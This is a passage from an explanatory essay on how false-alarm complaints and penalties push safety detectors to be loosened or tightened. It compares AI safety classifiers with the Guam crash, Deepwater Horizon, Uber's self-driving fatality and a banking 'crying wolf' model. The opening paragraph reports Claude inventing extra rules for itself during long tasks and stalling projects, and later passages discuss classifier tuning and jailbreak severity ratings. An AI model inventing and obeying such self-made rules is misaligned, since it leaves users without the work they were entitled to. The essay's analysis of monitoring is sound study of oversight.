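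Complaints can also lead an operator to loosen a classifier that isn't causing the problem. Infobae reports Arbus's explanation that Claude sometimes invents extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic saw this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. A user whose project stalls may mistake this behavior for a classifier's false alarm. Lowering the classifier's sensitivity would then let more dangerous requests through without fixing the stalled project.

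Customers probably determined how quickly Anthropic made the changes, and Anthropic had wanted to make most of them anyway. Its published figures show that the classifiers block far less than they used to, but it is unclear whether they also catch fewer harmful exchanges.

### Alarms that people turned off

Three fatal accidents show people turning down a safety system because of false alarms, with the consequences on record.

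On 6 August 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill on its night approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The airport's radar software included a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts a controller when an aircraft flies dangerously low. It had given so many nuisance warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, had reprogrammed it to ignore everything within 54 nautical miles, leaving only a one-mile-wide ring beyond that limit active. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the original software would have raised a warning 64 seconds before impact, long enough for the controller to alert the crew.

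The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's handling of the approach and his colleagues' failure to check him, and it listed the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning as a contributing factor. The FAA, which had no product to sell or customers to keep, inhibited the warning because it was annoying. An inspection in 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited, but nobody followed up.

On 20 April 2010 gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. The rig's general alarm could sound automatically when sensors detected gas or fire, but Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that it had been "inhibited" for about a year. The sensors still reported to the bridge, but the general alarm sounded only if an officer pressed a button. The motive is disputed. Williams said managers did not want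 false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted practice at sea.

Williams said the motive for the alarm setting was annoyance, while Transocean said the setting let an officer confirm an emergency before waking everyone. Investigators found that many decisions about the well itself saved time and money, but there is little evidence of a commercial motive for the alarm setting. The setting put a human reviewer between the detector and the response, and on the night of the explosion that reviewer faced many gas alarms at once. An officer sounded the general alarm only after the first explosion. An earlier warning might have helped some of the injured, but it may not have saved those who died, most of whom were working on or near the drill floor.

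Uber's case comes closest to showing commercial pressure loosening a detector. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. With 1.2 seconds left, it judged a collision imminent. Uber had programmed the car to then hold back its response for one second while the system checked the danger or the safety driver took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. Whenever its own system was driving, Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

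Hard braking for the full 1.2 seconds could not have prevented the collision, but by a rough calculation it would have slowed the car from about 44 miles an hour to about 25, rather than the 39 at which it hit her. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of the road, and it also criticised Uber's weak safety assessment and supervision.

Avoiding needless emergency braking is a sound operational aim, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Uber may also have had a commercial aim. Business Insider, citing unnamed insiders, reported later in 2018 that Uber's team wanted a smoother ride before a demonstration for the new chief executive. The NTSB made no such finding.

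Nothing bad happened for a long time after the changes at Guam and on the rig, but dangers were so rare that the same would have been true with a detector that missed every one. The uneventful record could still easily have persuaded people that the changes were safe. An AI operator who loosens a novelty detector and sees no incident for a year has almost as little evidence that the change was safe.

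### Pressure towards more alarms

Companies also face penalties for misses. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test within days of Herzberg's death, and Uber later removed action suppression. Legal liability put less direct pressure on Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, prosecutors decided it was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. If courts mostly punish the person who was supposed to be watching, the company has less reason to keep its detector sensitive.

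Penalties can also be too strong. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate, and they face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions they hardly suspect, until the reports no longer help investigators find launderers.

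A simplified version of the bank's decision shows why. Let p be the chance that a transaction is money laundering, d the chance that the authorities would later discover it, F the fine for not reporting it and c the cost of filing a report. The bank does best to report when

p × d × F > c

so it reports any transaction for which p exceeds c / (dF). If a report costs $50, the chance of discovery is 10% and the fine is $100,000, the bank reports everything with at least a 0.5% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, it reports everything above 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000. Investigators can read only so many reports. In the extreme case the bank reports every transaction, which gives them no more guidance than if it had reported none.

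Takáts argued that the US evidence fitted his model, and he proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example with the higher fine, a $500 fee would raise the reporting threshold to about one chance in 1,800, so the bank would stop reporting transactions it barely suspects.

The suspension of Fable 5 resembles a very large fine for a single miss. Fable was off the market for nearly three weeks and returned with a classifier that flags more harmless coding, as Takáts's model would predict. However, a bank's surplus reports burden investigators, whereas excess flags from a classifier that triggers a fallback give customers worse answers. Those customers' complaints act like Takáts's fee, because they give the operator a reason to avoid false alarms.

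Commercial pressure can therefore correct a detector that fear of punishment has made too sensitive. It leads to a sensible threshold only if the penalty for a miss is also about right. Users complain about false alarms every day, while a government may intervene over misses only once in several years, or only after a disaster.

Takáts's model would apply more closely if AI companies had to report flagged activity to the authorities. Anthropic has already committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. If it faced a severe penalty for leaving one out, it would have reason to report trivial cases as well. It is drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by the abilities it adds, the number of tasks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack and how easily others could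 find it. This could stop a minor finding from setting off another suspension, but the companies writing the scale would also gain from one that rates too few jailbreaks as serious.
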